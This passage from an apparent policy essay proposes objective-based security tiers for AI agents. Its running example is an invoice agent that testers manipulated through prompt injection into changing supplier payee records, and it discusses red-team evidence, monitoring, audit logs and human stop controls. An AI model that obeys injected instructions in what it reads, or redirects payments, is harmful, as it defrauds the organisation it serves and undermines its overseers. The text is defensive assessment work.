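| "The model blocks 99% of injections." | "Testers who knew the defence made 2,000 attempts on this agent, using 40 different tricks, and changed a supplier record 20 times. This supports no tier for the payee objective, which tolerates no loss." |
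| "The invoice agent is Tier 3." | "The payee objective is at Tier 4 for the harness. Confidentiality has no tier." |

Each new version begins with an objective or a result and mentions technology only as evidence. The assumptions should stay next to the claim, because a salesperson who copies the claim into a brochure will leave out assumptions stated on another page. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots, similarly recommends that a deployment claim specify its operating conditions and the changes that require restriction or revalidation.

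### Cost, disputes and uncertain buyers

Tiers defined this way take more work to audit than a list of mechanisms. For a Tier 3 claim, someone has to follow the argument, run the script and test the people the claim relies on. Customers of the same payment service could share evidence about it, but each would still have to test its own employees. A company can reduce this work by seeking tiers only for objectives where failure would be expensive.

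The tiers can also lead to disputes, because a seller and a buyer may disagree about whether the testers were skilled enough or whether an assumption is realistic. A checklist avoids these disputes only because it doesn't cover those questions. Some of the disputes are useful. If the head of purchasing doubts that employees really phone suppliers, the company should hear that before it relies on those calls.

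The objection about buyers is harder to answer, because a tier claim comes with conditions that the buyer has to check, whereas "the agent has its own login" is simply true or false. A buyer without security staff may get little from a precise claim it can't evaluate. Anthropic says in its reply to NIST that companies in regulated sectors can't make informed decisions about risk without standardised ways to evaluate threats such as prompt injection against their own uses. Tiers that each company words for itself don't provide a standard way to evaluate those threats.

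A separate baseline list can meet part of this need. Anthropic names several established practices that could go on it, including sandboxing, giving agents only the access they need, monitoring for unusual behaviour and keeping audit logs. The invoice agent's owner might require that every agent

- has its own credentials, which appear in no shared file;
- has no permission that its task doesn't need;
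- writes to a log that it can't edit;
- has a named person who can stop it.

Such a list is easy to audit and compare, and it catches careless mistakes that a team absorbed in a clever argument might overlook. But it has to stay separate from the tiers. Meeting every item earns no tier, and a company shouldn't call the list "Tier 0" or add its score to anything. The original invoice agent could have met at least three of the four items and still paid the criminal, because editing bank details was part of its task.

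### Locking in a design too early

Anthropic also warns NIST that overly prescriptive approaches could lock in particular design patterns before anyone knows which work best. It makes this argument most strongly for multi-agent systems, where companies are still trying many architectures. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from fewer rules.

Human approval of agents' actions shows why the argument is still a good one. Requiring a person to approve every action might have seemed prudent when agents took only a few, but approval fatigue makes it unreliable when they take hundreds. Anthropic wants oversight to shift towards reviewing plans, answering the model's questions and looking closely at irreversible actions, while keeping individual approvals where they still help. A tier that required approval of every action would keep companies using that control after it had stopped working,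 and would exclude better designs not yet invented.

Defining tiers by claim and evidence avoids most of this problem, because any design can qualify. The definitions still somewhat favor rules outside the model. A system could reach Tier 3 with a crude rule of this kind, but would stay at Tier 2 if it relied only on a model that almost never obeyed an injection. That preference is justified while nobody can prove how a model will behave, and the definitions would have to change if someone found a way to prove it.

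The baseline list does prescribe mechanisms, so the argument applies to it more directly. But Anthropic itself says basic care with credentials and permissions in agent tools lags behind the standard elsewhere, and it asks NIST to describe what "secure by default" should mean for people who build agent tools. Making an old rule such as "no credentials in shared files" mandatory is unlikely to block a better design. The list should be short, have a review date, and accept another mechanism if its owner can show it serves the same purpose.

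### Problems that remain

Nobody has settled how much evidence a tier requires. Two honest assessors could disagree about whether 20 planted payments adequately test a clerk, and assign different tiers to the same objective. No recognised body resolves such disagreements for these illustrative tiers. Publishing the evidence lets a buyer see why the assessors disagree, but the buyer still has to decide which assessment to accept.

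Some useful tasks may never reach Tier 3 for the objective that matters most. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads an email and adds an event to the calendar if the email is a meeting request. The untrusted text has to influence the action, and they note that no one has a principled account of which such tasks can be secured. Asking the user to confirm each event brings back approval fatigue.

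It is also unclear how to combine tiers when agents from different companies work together. Suppose a supplier's agent starts sending invoices to the invoice agent, and each company has Tier 3 for its own payment objective. The agents might still exchange thousands of corrections about one disputed invoice, leaving other suppliers waiting weeks for payment. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. The companies could write a joint objective about such delays, but they would first have to agree on who gathers the evidence and who can stop both agents.
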